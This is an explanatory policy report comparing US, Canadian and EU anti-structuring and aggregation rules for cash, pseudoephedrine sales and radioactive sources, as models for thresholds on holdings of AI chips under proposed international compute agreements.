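# Anti-structuring rules in financial reporting as a model for aggregating small holdings of AI chips

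## Reporting thresholds for cash and AI chips, and what splitting does to them

A reporting threshold is the amount above which a person or firm must declare a transaction or a holding to an authority. It spares people below it the paperwork and leaves the authority with fewer reports to read. But anyone who wants to avoid declaring a large amount can easily divide it into parts that each fall below the threshold. US rules on cash have addressed this problem since the 1970s. Some researchers now propose thresholds for holdings of AI chips, the processors specialised for training or running AI models. A company or a state could divide its chips in much the same way, so the cash rules are an obvious place to look for a remedy.

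### The report on cash

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial institutions to help government agencies detect and prevent financial crime. Its best-known requirement is the currency transaction report. A bank must file one with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Casinos and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, must also file these reports. Only notes and coins count as cash, so a $500,000 wire transfer does not trigger a report.

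Someone who sells a car for $12,000 in cash and banks the money has done nothing wrong, but the bank still files a report. The report gives investigators a record that a named person handled a lot of cash on a known date, which they would struggle to reconstruct later. Agencies can use these records in cases of drug trafficking, terrorism and fraud, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

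Financial institutions must also file suspicious activity reports when a pattern looks unlawful, even if nobody has crossed the cash threshold. These reports have lower limits of $2,000 or $5,000, depending on the circumstances (Office of Sen. Kennedy, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). Above those limits, the bank has to judge whether the activity is suspicious, whereas a currency transaction report depends only on the total amount of cash.

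### A number unchanged since 1972

Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Inflation alone has therefore cut the threshold to about one-seventh of its original real value, making the rule stricter.

Filings rose by about 62 percent after fiscal year 2002, and GAO thinks inflation may have contributed. GAO estimates that institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014 if the threshold had been adjusted for inflation. Law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports during the period GAO reviewed. In separate work, GAO cites a FinCEN analysis that found banks would have filed 65 percent fewer cash reports in 2018 if the threshold had been twice as high. If that is right, about two-thirds of their reports that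 year concerned sums between $10,000 and $20,000. Most reports under a chip threshold would probably also concern holdings just above it, if small holders outnumber large ones.

Two bills in Congress would raise the $10,000 threshold. The House's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would give Treasury 180 days to change each $10,000 figure in its cash-report regulations to $30,000, and would require it to adjust the new figure for consumer prices every five years, rounding to the nearest $500. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and it went onto the House calendar in March. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act has the same $30,000 figure and a similar five-year adjustment. Neither bill has become law. The proposed $30,000 is well under half of GAO's inflation-adjusted amount.

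Treasury does not need to wait for either, because its own regulations set the threshold, and lawmakers of both parties have pressed it to act. In June 2026 House Republicans asked FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, for higher thresholds. Their letter put the financial sector's cost of complying with the Act at an estimated $59 billion a year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Under similar pressure in July, Gacki said the thresholds were under discussion "at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026), though FinCEN had left them out of its related rule proposal. By 15 September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had told lawmakers that Treasury might raise them and might also consider how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). No rule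 has followed, and in late 2026 the general threshold is still $10,000.

FinCEN has lowered the reporting threshold along part of the Mexican border. It requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000, according to Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. An earlier order, in force from March to September 2026, did the same in listed border counties and postal areas. It also made businesses verify each such customer's identity, and PolicyRisk notes that they could not enter "known customer" on the form instead. Bessent's idea would give long-standing customers more room under the threshold, but that would also make an old account more useful to someone looking for a nominee, a person who holds or moves something on another's behalf.

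### Splitting $27,000

If a customer deposits $27,000 in cash all at once, the bank reports it. If the customer instead makes three deposits of $9,000, each is under the $10,000 threshold, and a bank that checked each deposit separately would report nothing, although the same money has reached the same account.

Keeping every part of a sum *S* at or below a threshold *T* takes at least *S*/*T* parts, rounded up. For $27,000 and a $10,000 threshold, *S*/*T* is 2.7, so three deposits are enough. If the threshold were $30,000, the customer would have no reason to split. At the border level, where reporting starts at exactly $1,000, the same sum takes 28 deposits, because 27 deposits of $1,000 would each be reported. Each deposit requires a trip to a counter, where the clerk may remember the last one.

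A low reporting threshold makes splitting laborious and easier to notice, but it also produces many reports about innocent people. Raising the threshold reduces the number of reports but lets larger sums go unreported without being split. Any threshold applied to each part separately will still miss a large sum split into small enough parts.

### Chips, sites and holders

Developing a leading AI model takes thousands of AI chips. The chips are expensive and specialised, and they come from a concentrated supply chain, so they are easier to count than software or research ideas. Because chips vary greatly in power, proposals use the H100-equivalent, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA. A chip with three times the capacity of an H100 counts as three.

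Proposed international agreements would require holders to declare chip holdings above a set size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

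Nobody can count those operations from outside a building, so the draft relies on tracking the hardware. Governments would find existing chips, partly through mandatory reporting, and track new ones from production onwards. They would allow concentrations above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. The chip count would serve as a proxy for worrying training, much as cash reports serve as a proxy for possible crime. No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for one does not yet exist.

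Anyone who writes a chip threshold has to choose between a per-site threshold, which applies to each location separately, and an aggregate threshold, which applies to everything one holder or one state has, wherever it is. A cache here means a store of chips at one place, declared or not. Suppose the threshold is 100 H100-equivalents (a number chosen only for the arithmetic) and a company has 270, in three caches of 90. The company declares nothing under a per-site threshold and all 270 under an aggregate one.

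An inspector can check a per-site threshold by counting the chips in one building, without knowing who owns the chips elsewhere. To apply an aggregate threshold, the authority must know who owns the chips, and ownership is easier to disguise than a room full of servers. But a per-site threshold has the same weakness as a cash rule that considers each deposit separately. Chips spread across sites that each fall below the threshold could together do the work it is meant to catch, though at extra cost. The paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that regulators must design their rules to detect and prevent such evasion.

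### Adding up, punishing purpose, finding patterns

Financial law does three things about the customer with $27,000, and which of them matters depends mostly on timing.

If the customer makes all three deposits on one day, the bank adds them together under an aggregation rule, which treats several transactions or holdings as one when comparing them with a threshold. The total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files the report it would have filed for a single deposit, without having to ask why the customer came three times. The rule doesn't cover deposits spread over Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and GAO found that even the same-day aggregation requirements needed clarification. An aggregate threshold for chips is also an aggregation rule, and it needs an attribution rule that uses ownership or control to determine whose holding something is. Otherwise, three companies with the same parent could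 hold 90 chips each without having their holdings added together.

A customer who spreads the deposits over three days commits the federal crime of structuring only if the purpose was to avoid the required report. Under this purpose test, a shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a day and banks it each evening commits no offence, even though the deposits are exactly the same. An effect test would prohibit the split whatever the reason for it, which would be easier to apply but would also catch the shopkeeper. Chips raise the same difficulty, since a company may have 90 chips at each of three sites because its customers live in three regions, or because it wanted to keep each site below the reporting threshold.

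Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the splitting. A teller or a bank's monitoring software can flag three $9,000 deposits in a row, and the bank can file a suspicious activity report even though each deposit is too small to trigger a currency transaction report. Such a pattern helps investigators begin to prove that the depositor meant to evade reporting, which is hard to do from a single deposit. For chips, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting among its countermeasures, so researchers have already begun to borrow from financial enforcement.

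### A flow of cash and a stock of chips

A currency transaction report records a cash transaction on a particular day, and the money may be somewhere else within days. Any rule that adds up cash transactions must therefore choose a period, and a customer can always wait for the next one. Chips remain in place after they are bought. A company that buys 90 H100-equivalents in March, 90 in June and 90 in September has 270 in October, and an authority that asks for the total on one date gets the same answer however slowly the company bought them. Spreading purchases over time, the most common trick with cash, therefore does little against a threshold on holdings. The evader's remaining option is to spread the chips across places and owners.

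Because chips last, many of them would already exist when a reporting rule took effect. A chip agreement would therefore have to begin with a search for existing chips, whereas the Bank Secrecy Act could begin with the next deposit. Scher and colleagues devote an appendix to ways of locating chips that people have already bought.

Cash reporting also differs from chip reporting because a bank, with its own legal duty to report, stands between the customer and the authority. The bank sees the cash, knows the customer and files the form even if the customer objects. If a customer hears about the report and asks to deposit $9,999 instead, the teller has grounds for a suspicious activity report. A company that declares its own chips has no such intermediary, and its staff answer to the party with a reason to under-declare. Chip makers, distributors and data-centre operators could take over some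 of the bank's role, since they know what they sold or house, though a maker loses track of a chip once someone resells it.

It is even harder to stop a state from hiding chips, because its government can pressure every company inside its borders. Partly for this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues does not depend on declarations. It gives intelligence agencies a large role and adds power-consumption monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site they suspect.

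## How banks add separate cash transactions together

US banks have had a rule for adding separate cash transactions together since 1987. It is section 1010.313 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Treasury's original 1972 regulation required banks to report each transaction above $10,000 and defined a transaction as the physical transfer of currency from one person to another. It did not specify whether a bank should add together two transfers of $6,000. By the mid-1980s, courts disagreed on the question. One federal appeals court held that someone who bought cashier's cheques at several branches of a bank on one day had made a single transaction. Another held that a bank did not have to report anything when a customer and his agents bought several cheques from it at different times of the same day. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) surveys these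 cases and quotes the amendment in which Treasury answered the question that April.

### What the regulation adds up

The first paragraph of eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, as in force in August 2026, treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, together with any facility, wherever it is, that keeps records of those branches' transactions. A customer who deposits $6,000 in Boston and $5,000 in Seattle has therefore dealt with one bank, which cannot avoid adding the deposits together by keeping its records abroad.

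The second paragraph tells the bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they come to more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions can therefore be linked by who makes them or by whom they are made for. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in his employer's. Because the same person made both deposits, a bank that knows about both must report $11,000 and identify both the man and his employer on the form. Deposits by different people can also be linked, as when several employees each bring in some of a shop's takings, because they are all acting on behalf of the shop.

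Banks total cash in and cash out separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day has two totals of $6,000, and neither requires a report. Banks also don't subtract withdrawals from deposits.

BankersOnline's *Bank Secrecy Basics, Part 6 Multiple Transactions* defines a bank's business day as the day on which the bank routinely posts transactions to accounts. Money that arrives at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts towards the next business day.

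### A bakery with two branches to choose from

Suppose a bakery has an account at a bank that posts transactions from Monday to Friday. Ana owns the bakery, and Ben and Carla work there. The bank has a north branch and a south branch.

| Day | Who and where | Cash | Counts towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friday | Ana, north branch | $7,000 into the bakery's account | Friday |
| Saturday | Ana, night deposit box at the north branch | $2,500 into the bakery's account | Monday |
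| Monday | Ben, south branch | $4,000 into the bakery's account | Monday |
| Monday | Carla, north branch | $4,500 into the bakery's account | Monday |
| Monday | Ben, south branch | $5,000 into his own account | Monday |
| Monday | Ana, north branch | $6,000 out of the bakery's account | Monday |
| Tuesday | Ana, north branch | $9,800 into the bakery's account | Tuesday |

The bank has to file one report, for Monday. Three deposits on the bakery's behalf count towards that day ($2,500, $4,000 and $4,500), and they total $11,000. The $2,500 was deposited on Saturday, but the weekend rule counts it towards Monday. If Saturday's deposit had counted towards Friday instead, the totals would have been $9,500 for Friday and $8,500 for Monday, and the bank would not have had to file a report.

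Ben deposited $9,000 on Monday, $4,000 for the bakery and $5,000 of his own. Because he made both deposits, they also count together as his total, which is under the threshold. Had he put $6,500 into his own account, his total would have been $10,500 and the bank would have had to report that as well, provided it knew that the same man had made both deposits. Ana's withdrawal is the only cash out, so it requires no report. If the rule subtracted withdrawals from deposits, the bakery's Monday total would drop to $5,000 and the bank would not have to file its one report.

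Between Friday and Tuesday the bakery paid in $27,800, and the report covers $11,000 of it. Nobody in the example has done anything wrong.

### Whose knowledge is the bank's

These rules apply only if the bank knows about the transactions and the link between them. FinCEN's *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992), on currency transaction reports (CTRs), defines this knowledge to include what a partner, director, officer or employee knows, and the information in any existing system, automated or manual, that lets the bank add transactions together.

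In one of the ruling's examples, an internal auditor reads the previous day's cash report and finds five deposits to one department store's account, made at three offices and totaling $25,000. Under rules that no longer apply, the store had an exemption for deposits of up to $17,000 a day, and each of the five was below that. Perhaps no teller knew of more than one or two of them, but the auditor has seen the total, so the bank knows it and must file a report.

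When an auditor discovers the total afterward, the report contains less information, because tellers do not ask for identification on deposits too small to report and the depositors have already left. FinCEN asked banks to make a reasonable effort to find the missing details, such as by searching their records or telephoning the customer, and otherwise to tick a box explaining that details were missing. The form still recorded the number of transactions and branches involved and the branches' postal codes, so an investigator would learn where the money was deposited, though perhaps not who deposited it.

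The word "existing" in FinCEN's definition affects how much a firm has to report. According to a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees US broker-dealers, the 1987 rule did not require brokers to buy new systems to detect several transactions on the same day. A firm with good software therefore knows about more transactions, and has to report more, than a firm with poor software. A chip rule that depended on what a distributor knew would reward ignorance in the same way, unless it also required the distributor to keep records that could be added up.

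Large organisations raise a further problem, because the relevant facts may be split among employees. *Bank of New England* is the usual authority on this, although it decided less than its reputation might suggest. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to the bank's Prudential branch and handed one teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Each time, the teller gave him all the cash at once, and the total was more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

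The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough, and it acquitted two former head tellers of aiding the failure to report. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the instruction. It reasoned that companies routinely divide knowledge among their staff and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew everything required.

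The pieces of knowledge in question, however, were about the law, since the instruction concerned whether the bank knew that it had to report withdrawals like McDonough's. The case did not involve adding transactions together either. The court held that each visit was a single transfer of more than $10,000, however many cheques McDonough used, and called the new aggregation rule irrelevant. To convict, the prosecution also had to show that the bank broke the law wilfully, either through an employee who did so or through flagrant indifference as an organisation. There was a good deal of evidence of wilfulness, including an internal memo of May 1983 that told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions above $10,000 in a day, and a former teller's testimony that a head teller had once decided against filing because McDonough was "a good customer".

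It remains uncertain how the doctrine applies when a woman deposits $4,000 with each of three tellers at different branches and the tellers don't share information. On the court's broad reasoning, the bank knows about all three deposits and therefore knows the total. FinCEN's definition seems to require a person or a system able to combine them. The two readings lead to the same result when the bank's software produces a daily total for each account. They lead to different results when the deposits go into different accounts and could be connected only by recognizing the depositor's face.

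### Companies with the same owner

The phrase "on behalf of any person" is easy to apply to a bakery with one account, but harder to apply when one person owns several companies. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons, so a bank should not add their cash together solely because they have the same owner.

Some facts can rebut the presumption that separate businesses operate independently. FinCEN's 2012 guidance mentions businesses that share the same employees and address, a business whose account repeatedly pays another's expenses, and business accounts that repeatedly pay the owner's personal bills. A 2001 ruling had dealt only with a man who owned three companies and habitually used one company's money to pay the costs of the others. The 2012 guidance covers more situations but gives no formula. The bank decides, using information it obtains in the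 ordinary course of business.

In FinCEN's example, companies A and B share an owner and an address, and they continually mix their funds. The bank has already concluded that they are not independent. An employee of A deposits $6,000, an employee of B deposits $5,000 on the same business day, and the bank reports $11,000. If the companies had separate premises, staff and books, FinCEN says the bank should not combine the deposits, so it would not file a report. Once a bank decides that companies are not independent, it adds their transactions together from then on.

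In 2018, FinCEN restated that banks should presume businesses with a common owner are separate unless the bank has "an affirmative reason to believe otherwise", as quoted in Bankers Compliance's *CTRs*. This seems fair to someone who runs a restaurant and a car wash as separate businesses, but it also gives each company its own $10,000 daily reporting threshold. The owner loses that advantage by making both companies' deposits in person, because the bank then counts both as deposits "by" one individual, whoever owns the money.

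A chip rule with the same presumption would let a parent company divide its chips among subsidiaries, as long as they kept their staff and accounts separate. That seems like the wrong default, because a parent company can direct what its subsidiaries compute whether or not they share an office, and large firms can easily afford separate bookkeeping.

### Other ways to draw the line

Canada has a similar rule, but with a different time window and different criteria for linking transactions. The Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Regulations* (2002) treat cash receipts that total C$10,000 or more within 24 consecutive hours as a single transaction if the business knows that the same person made them, that they were made on behalf of the same person, or that the money is for the same beneficiary. Two deposits of exactly C$5,000 are therefore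 enough, whereas the US rule requires a total above US$10,000.

A deposit at four on Monday afternoon and another at nine on Tuesday morning are only 17 hours apart, so a bank can add them together under the Canadian wording even though they fall on different US business days. If the bank started its 24 hours at a fixed time each day, it would still separate some deposits made close together. The Canadian rule would also group the bakery's deposits differently. If Ana came in early enough on Tuesday, her $9,800 would fall within 24 hours of the $4,000 and $4,500 that Ben and Carla deposited for the bakery, for a total of $18,300. Saturday's $2,500 would probably not count, because it came more than 24 hours before Monday's deposits.

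Canada also requires businesses that receive $10,000 or more in cash to take reasonable measures to find out whether the person is acting for someone else. If they can't tell but have reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is, they must record those grounds. The aggregation rule still depends on what the business knows, but this duty may help it learn more.

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, uses looser wording. Its thresholds for checking one-off customers also cover several "operations that appear to be linked". The word "appear" puts the focus on how the transactions look to bank staff, and the phrase sets no fixed time window.

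EU Regulation 2024/1624 defines linked transactions as two or more with an identical or similar "origin, destination and purpose", or with other relevant characteristics, over a specific period. Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* says the regulation applies from 10 July 2027. When linked transactions together reach a threshold, the business must carry out customer due diligence, meaning checks on who the customer is, but the total does not trigger a cash report. This rule matters mainly for people without a continuing relationship with the business. The general threshold for such one-off transactions is €10,000, with lower ones for some kinds, including €3,000 for cash.

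The EU's Authority for Anti-Money Laundering (AMLA) had to turn this definition into usable criteria. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships, occasional transactions* (2026), published for consultation in February, went well beyond the US tests. Businesses would consider whether customers are relatives or business partners, act in concert, or are subsidiaries or beneficial owners of the same parent company. They would also consider shared digital infrastructure, such as one internet address or device behind several payments. Payments towards the same invoice or order would point to a common purpose.

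In the US, sister companies are presumed independent, but in this list a common parent is a reason to look for a link. AMLA stressed that meeting a criterion does not automatically make transactions linked, and that transactions can be linked without meeting any of them. Like the US rule, the draft relies on information businesses have or ought to have. It does not require them to collect more from customers just for this purpose.

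AMLA set no fixed period for most businesses, only "a short timeframe" that depends on their nature, size and risks. It proposed a rolling month for currency exchange offices, money transmitters and some crypto-asset services. Under that proposal, someone who sent €900 abroad every few days would meet the €1,000 threshold for transfers with the second payment, if the payments had a similar origin, destination and purpose.

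The same three sectors would also have to consider whether a customer has made three or more transactions in any 12 months. If so, that points to a business relationship, and the checks apply to those whatever the amounts. I think this is the cleverest part of the draft, because it counts transactions regardless of size, so a person who divides a sum into smaller parts reaches the limit sooner.

The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) replied in May that the draft created significant legal and operational uncertainty. It wanted the criteria to serve as risk indicators, not automatic triggers. AMLA's text already said that the criteria had no automatic effect, but a bank may still struggle to show a supervisor that it properly considered a dozen open-ended criteria, as it must. The US rule catches less, but a bank can program most of it into its software. On 1 October 2026 AMLA sent its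 final draft to the European Commission and proposed that the standards apply six months after they enter into force.

### What the totals leave out

The US rule totals cash transactions separately for each business day. A shop could deposit exactly $10,000 on each of 250 business days, or $2.5 million in a year, without triggering a currency transaction report. The bank may know the shop's history, but the aggregation rule doesn't require it to add in deposits from earlier days.

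The rule also applies only within a single institution. The First Circuit's survey of cases includes a man who bought 14 cheques for about $9,900 each from 14 financial institutions, roughly $138,600 in all, and another who obtained $50,000 in three days through six cheques from six banks. The courts held that no bank had to report either man. The 1987 amendment would not have changed that, because it combines transactions across branches of one bank but not across separate banks. Whether the customers themselves committed a crime depends on their purpose.

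A bank has to add deposits together only if it knows they are connected. If two cousins with different surnames each deposit $8,000 of a third cousin's money in their own accounts, both deposits are on behalf of one person, so the rule covers them. But if the bank doesn't know that, it has no duty to add them up and breaks no rule by not filing a report. Nominees exploit this limit, though many families also avoid a report this way without meaning to.

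Because these gaps multiply, three people whom no bank connects, each using four banks on five days, could move up to $600,000 in amounts of $10,000 without triggering a report. A single chip registry would close the gaps between banks and between days, since every declaration would go to the same office and chips bought on different days could still be counted together. It would not by itself close the gap between people, because a registry can combine the holdings only of those identified as connected.

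## Limits on cold medicine, radioactive sources and handguns bought in small lots

US pharmacies share a registry of the kind that banks lack, and they use it to add up each customer's purchases of cold medicine at different shops. Many cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illegal laboratories turn into methamphetamine. Making methamphetamine takes far more pseudoephedrine than treating a cold, so Congress limited how much each customer can buy, and methamphetamine makers responded by splitting their purchases. Chips are goods, like cold medicine, radioactive sources and handguns, so the US rules on those goods may be more useful models for a chip rule than the rules on cash.

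### Two limits and a shared log

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 set a daily limit for sellers and a 30-day limit for buyers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), a shop may not sell anyone more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a calendar day, regardless of the number of transactions. The shop must keep the product out of customers' reach and check photo identification. For all but the smallest packages, it must also record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the time in a logbook, and keep each entry for at least two years.

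The buyer's limit is 9 grams in 30 days. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) describes the offence as knowingly or intentionally purchasing more than that. It makes sense to put this limit on the buyer because the buyer knows about every purchase, while a shop knows only its own sales. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the buyer wanted to avoid a record, so this offence is closer to an effect test than cash structuring is.

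Suppose a man buys 3.6 grams at each of three pharmacies on one day. Each pharmacy has stayed within its sales limit, but his total of 10.8 grams is over the limit for a buyer. With paper logbooks, the police could discover this only by going from shop to shop and comparing entries.

Electronic logs check purchases against the limits before the sale. The largest is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which the manufacturers of the medicines pay for. The pharmacy enters the customer's details, and the system counts the customer's purchases across all participating states. If the new purchase would break a limit, the clerk receives an alert to refuse the sale. Clerks can override the alert, for example if the customer threatens them.

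GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) reports that NPLEx recorded about 15.5 million purchases in 11 states in 2011 and blocked about 435,000 more, or 2.7 percent of all attempts. The blocked customers included some who were too young or had a methamphetamine conviction. The figures don't show how many of the others meant to make drugs and how many had lost count of their purchases.

### Tracking compared with prescriptions

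Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. GAO compared their results with those of the three states that had tracked sales electronically the longest. It used ten years of federal records of laboratory "incidents", meaning seizures of laboratories, dump sites, chemicals or glassware. It also interviewed officials in six states, chosen for variety rather than as a representative sample.

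| State | Approach | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky | Tracking from June 2008 | 616 | 310 | 743 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Tracking from 2006 | 329 | 114 | 784 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | Tracking from 2006 | 1,751 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,326 |
| Oregon | Prescription from July 2006 | 232 | 43 | 17 | 11 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from July 2010 | 359 | 182 | 960 | 321 |

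Incidents across the country fell from 24,155 in 2004 to 6,951 in 2007, as state and federal sales restrictions took effect. As *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* points out, the federal Act not only limited quantities but also introduced identity checks and moved the medicine behind the counter, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the quantity limit alone.

By 2010 the national figure had risen back to 15,314 despite electronic tracking. Officials gave GAO two main reasons. Drug makers had begun to recruit groups of buyers who each stayed within the limit, and a new production method let people make small batches with less pseudoephedrine, so one person's legal allowance went further. A chip threshold would likewise become less effective if developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

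The prescription states did better, but it is hard to say how much of the difference came from prescriptions. GAO estimated the effect in Oregon with a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change in one state with the change in others over the same years:

effect = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before)

GAO modeled the logarithm of laboratory seizures per 100,000 people, adjusting for factors such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. It found that the prescription rule was associated with a 97 percent fall in the seizure rate.

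That figure seems to overstate the rule's effect. Oregon's incidents had already dropped by 63 percent from their 2004 peak before the rule began. From 2005 to 2011 they fell by 95 percent, but incidents also fell by 94 percent in neighbouring Washington, which had no such rule. Two studies from 2012 had also reached conclusions contrary to GAO's. However, GAO's case is supported by a second model, which it ran on three of Oregon's neighbours as though they had adopted the rule and which showed no comparable reductions. The same model confirmed the direction of the effect in Oregon but fitted the earlier years too poorly to measure its size.

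In Mississippi, incidents fell by two-thirds from their peak, but federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of 2011, which gave the police less reason to report them. Recorded incidents also fell by more than half in Arkansas and Louisiana between 2009 and 2011. They rose in Kentucky and Tennessee despite the same shortage of money, so under-reporting is unlikely to explain all of the declines. Requiring prescriptions probably reduced the number of laboratories, but nobody has measured well by how much.

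They also made the medicine harder to get. In Mississippi, pharmacies sold or dispensed about 749,000 units in 2009 and 191,000 in 2011, excluding Walmart, which doesn't share its data. Sales of the main substitute did not rise. GAO could not determine whether this was because meth makers had been buying much of the pseudoephedrine or because people with colds went without.

Some residents avoided the prescription rule by shopping in neighbouring states. People with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases there between October 2011 and August 2012, and Arkansas and Alabama changed their laws to stop Mississippians from doing the same. Methamphetamine also remained easy to find in Oregon, because traffickers brought in the finished drug.

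Oregon and Mississippi have since repealed their prescription rules and gone back to tracking sales. Oregon's repeal took effect in January 2022, and the state joined a tracking system already used in 37 others, according to CHPA (2021), the manufacturers' trade association, which had long opposed the prescription rule. A legislative committee voted 9–0 for the change (Droppers, 2021, *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary*). When Mississippi's legislature voted for repeal, Our Tupelo, a regional news site, reported that methamphetamine makers now used less pseudoephedrine because alternatives had become cheaper.

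Mississippi limits buyers to 7.2 grams in 30 days and gives police real-time access to the log (Mississippi Board of Pharmacy, 2025). In Oregon, police can obtain the log's contents through a subpoena (Oregon Legislative Assembly, *Oregon Laws 2022*, 2022). A chip registry could follow either model, and companies that worry about revealing their holdings to competitors would presumably prefer Oregon's.

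### Groups who each stayed within the limit

Drug makers then turned to "smurfing", a term the police borrowed from cash structuring. An organiser recruits several people, each buys the legal amount at various shops, and the organiser pools the boxes. Some drug makers relied on family and friends. In larger operations, groups sold to brokers, who often supplied Mexican trafficking organisations that had laboratories in California. GAO lists students, elderly people and homeless people among the recruits. An electronic log can't block these purchases, because no single person exceeds the limit.

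False identification has the same effect with fewer people. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams in nine months, and the log had blocked them only once.

Using false names gained the ring little in quantity. Eight people using their own names could have bought 648 grams in nine months under the federal limit of 9 grams a month each. The ring's 664 grams, spread over 70 identities, came to about 9.5 grams each, or roughly one month's allowance. The false names probably served mainly to keep any one person from appearing in the log at the limit month after month.

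Officers in Indiana and Tennessee also complained to GAO that blocking sales had deprived them of evidence. Their earlier systems had let people exceed the limit and recorded it, which gave police a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. Once NPLEx began blocking those sales, the buyers no longer stood out. The designers of a chip registry face the same choice. Refusing an excessive sale stops the buyer from getting the chips that day, but allowing and recording it may lead investigators to the rest of the scheme. Refusal seems wiser for chips, since one sale could involve thousands of them and investigators might never recover them.

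### Radioactive sources behind one barrier

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the radioactive sources that hospitals use to treat cancer and engineers use to inspect welds. It divides quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous, and applies stricter security rules to categories 1 and 2. Unlike the limit on cold medicine, these rules apply to what a licensee holds, so they are the closest of the three to a threshold for AI chips.

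The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013) treats sources as aggregated if someone could reach them by breaching a single physical barrier and together they amount to at least a category 2 quantity. Different materials have different thresholds, so the licensee divides the amount of each material, *a*, by its threshold, *T*, and adds the results:

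*a*₁/*T*₁ + *a*₂/*T*₂ + … ≥ 1

Suppose a hospital has one radioactive material at 0.6 of its category 2 threshold and another at 0.5. If both are behind the same locked door, the fractions add up to 1.1, so the hospital has a category 2 quantity and must investigate the background of anyone who can reach the sources unescorted. It must have these arrangements in place before it brings the sources together. The stricter rules don't apply if the sources are behind separate locked doors, because neither reaches its threshold alone. The H100-equivalent puts chips of different power on one scale in much the same way.

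A hospital may therefore keep its radioactive sources apart to avoid the extra duties, and the rule still serves its purpose, because a thief would have to break through two barriers instead of one. That reasoning doesn't carry over to chips, because a chip threshold is aimed mainly at the owner, who has access to every building and can use the chips together without moving them to one place. An authority that copied the barrier rule would be adopting the weakest form of per-site threshold.

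The NRC has a broader test for special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, places that one licensee controls are "contiguous sites" if the Commission considers them close enough together to count as one for physical protection. A similar rule for chips would catch a company that split them between two neighbouring buildings, but not one that split them between two cities.

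### Undercover purchases from separate sellers

The barrier rule governs storage. To stop someone from collecting a dangerous amount of radioactive material through several small purchases, sellers have to check who is buying, and GAO has repeatedly tested whether they do. In 2016 its investigators used sham companies and an altered licence, and got sellers to agree to supply a dangerous quantity.

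For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two US sellers. They refused the shipments on delivery, so the material never left the control of the sellers and shippers. Each purchase was a category 3 quantity, for which the seller needed only a copy of the licence. For the larger quantities in categories 1 and 2, a seller must confirm the licence with the regulator or through a national verification system. GAO concluded that someone could have built up a category 2 quantity from several category 3 purchases.

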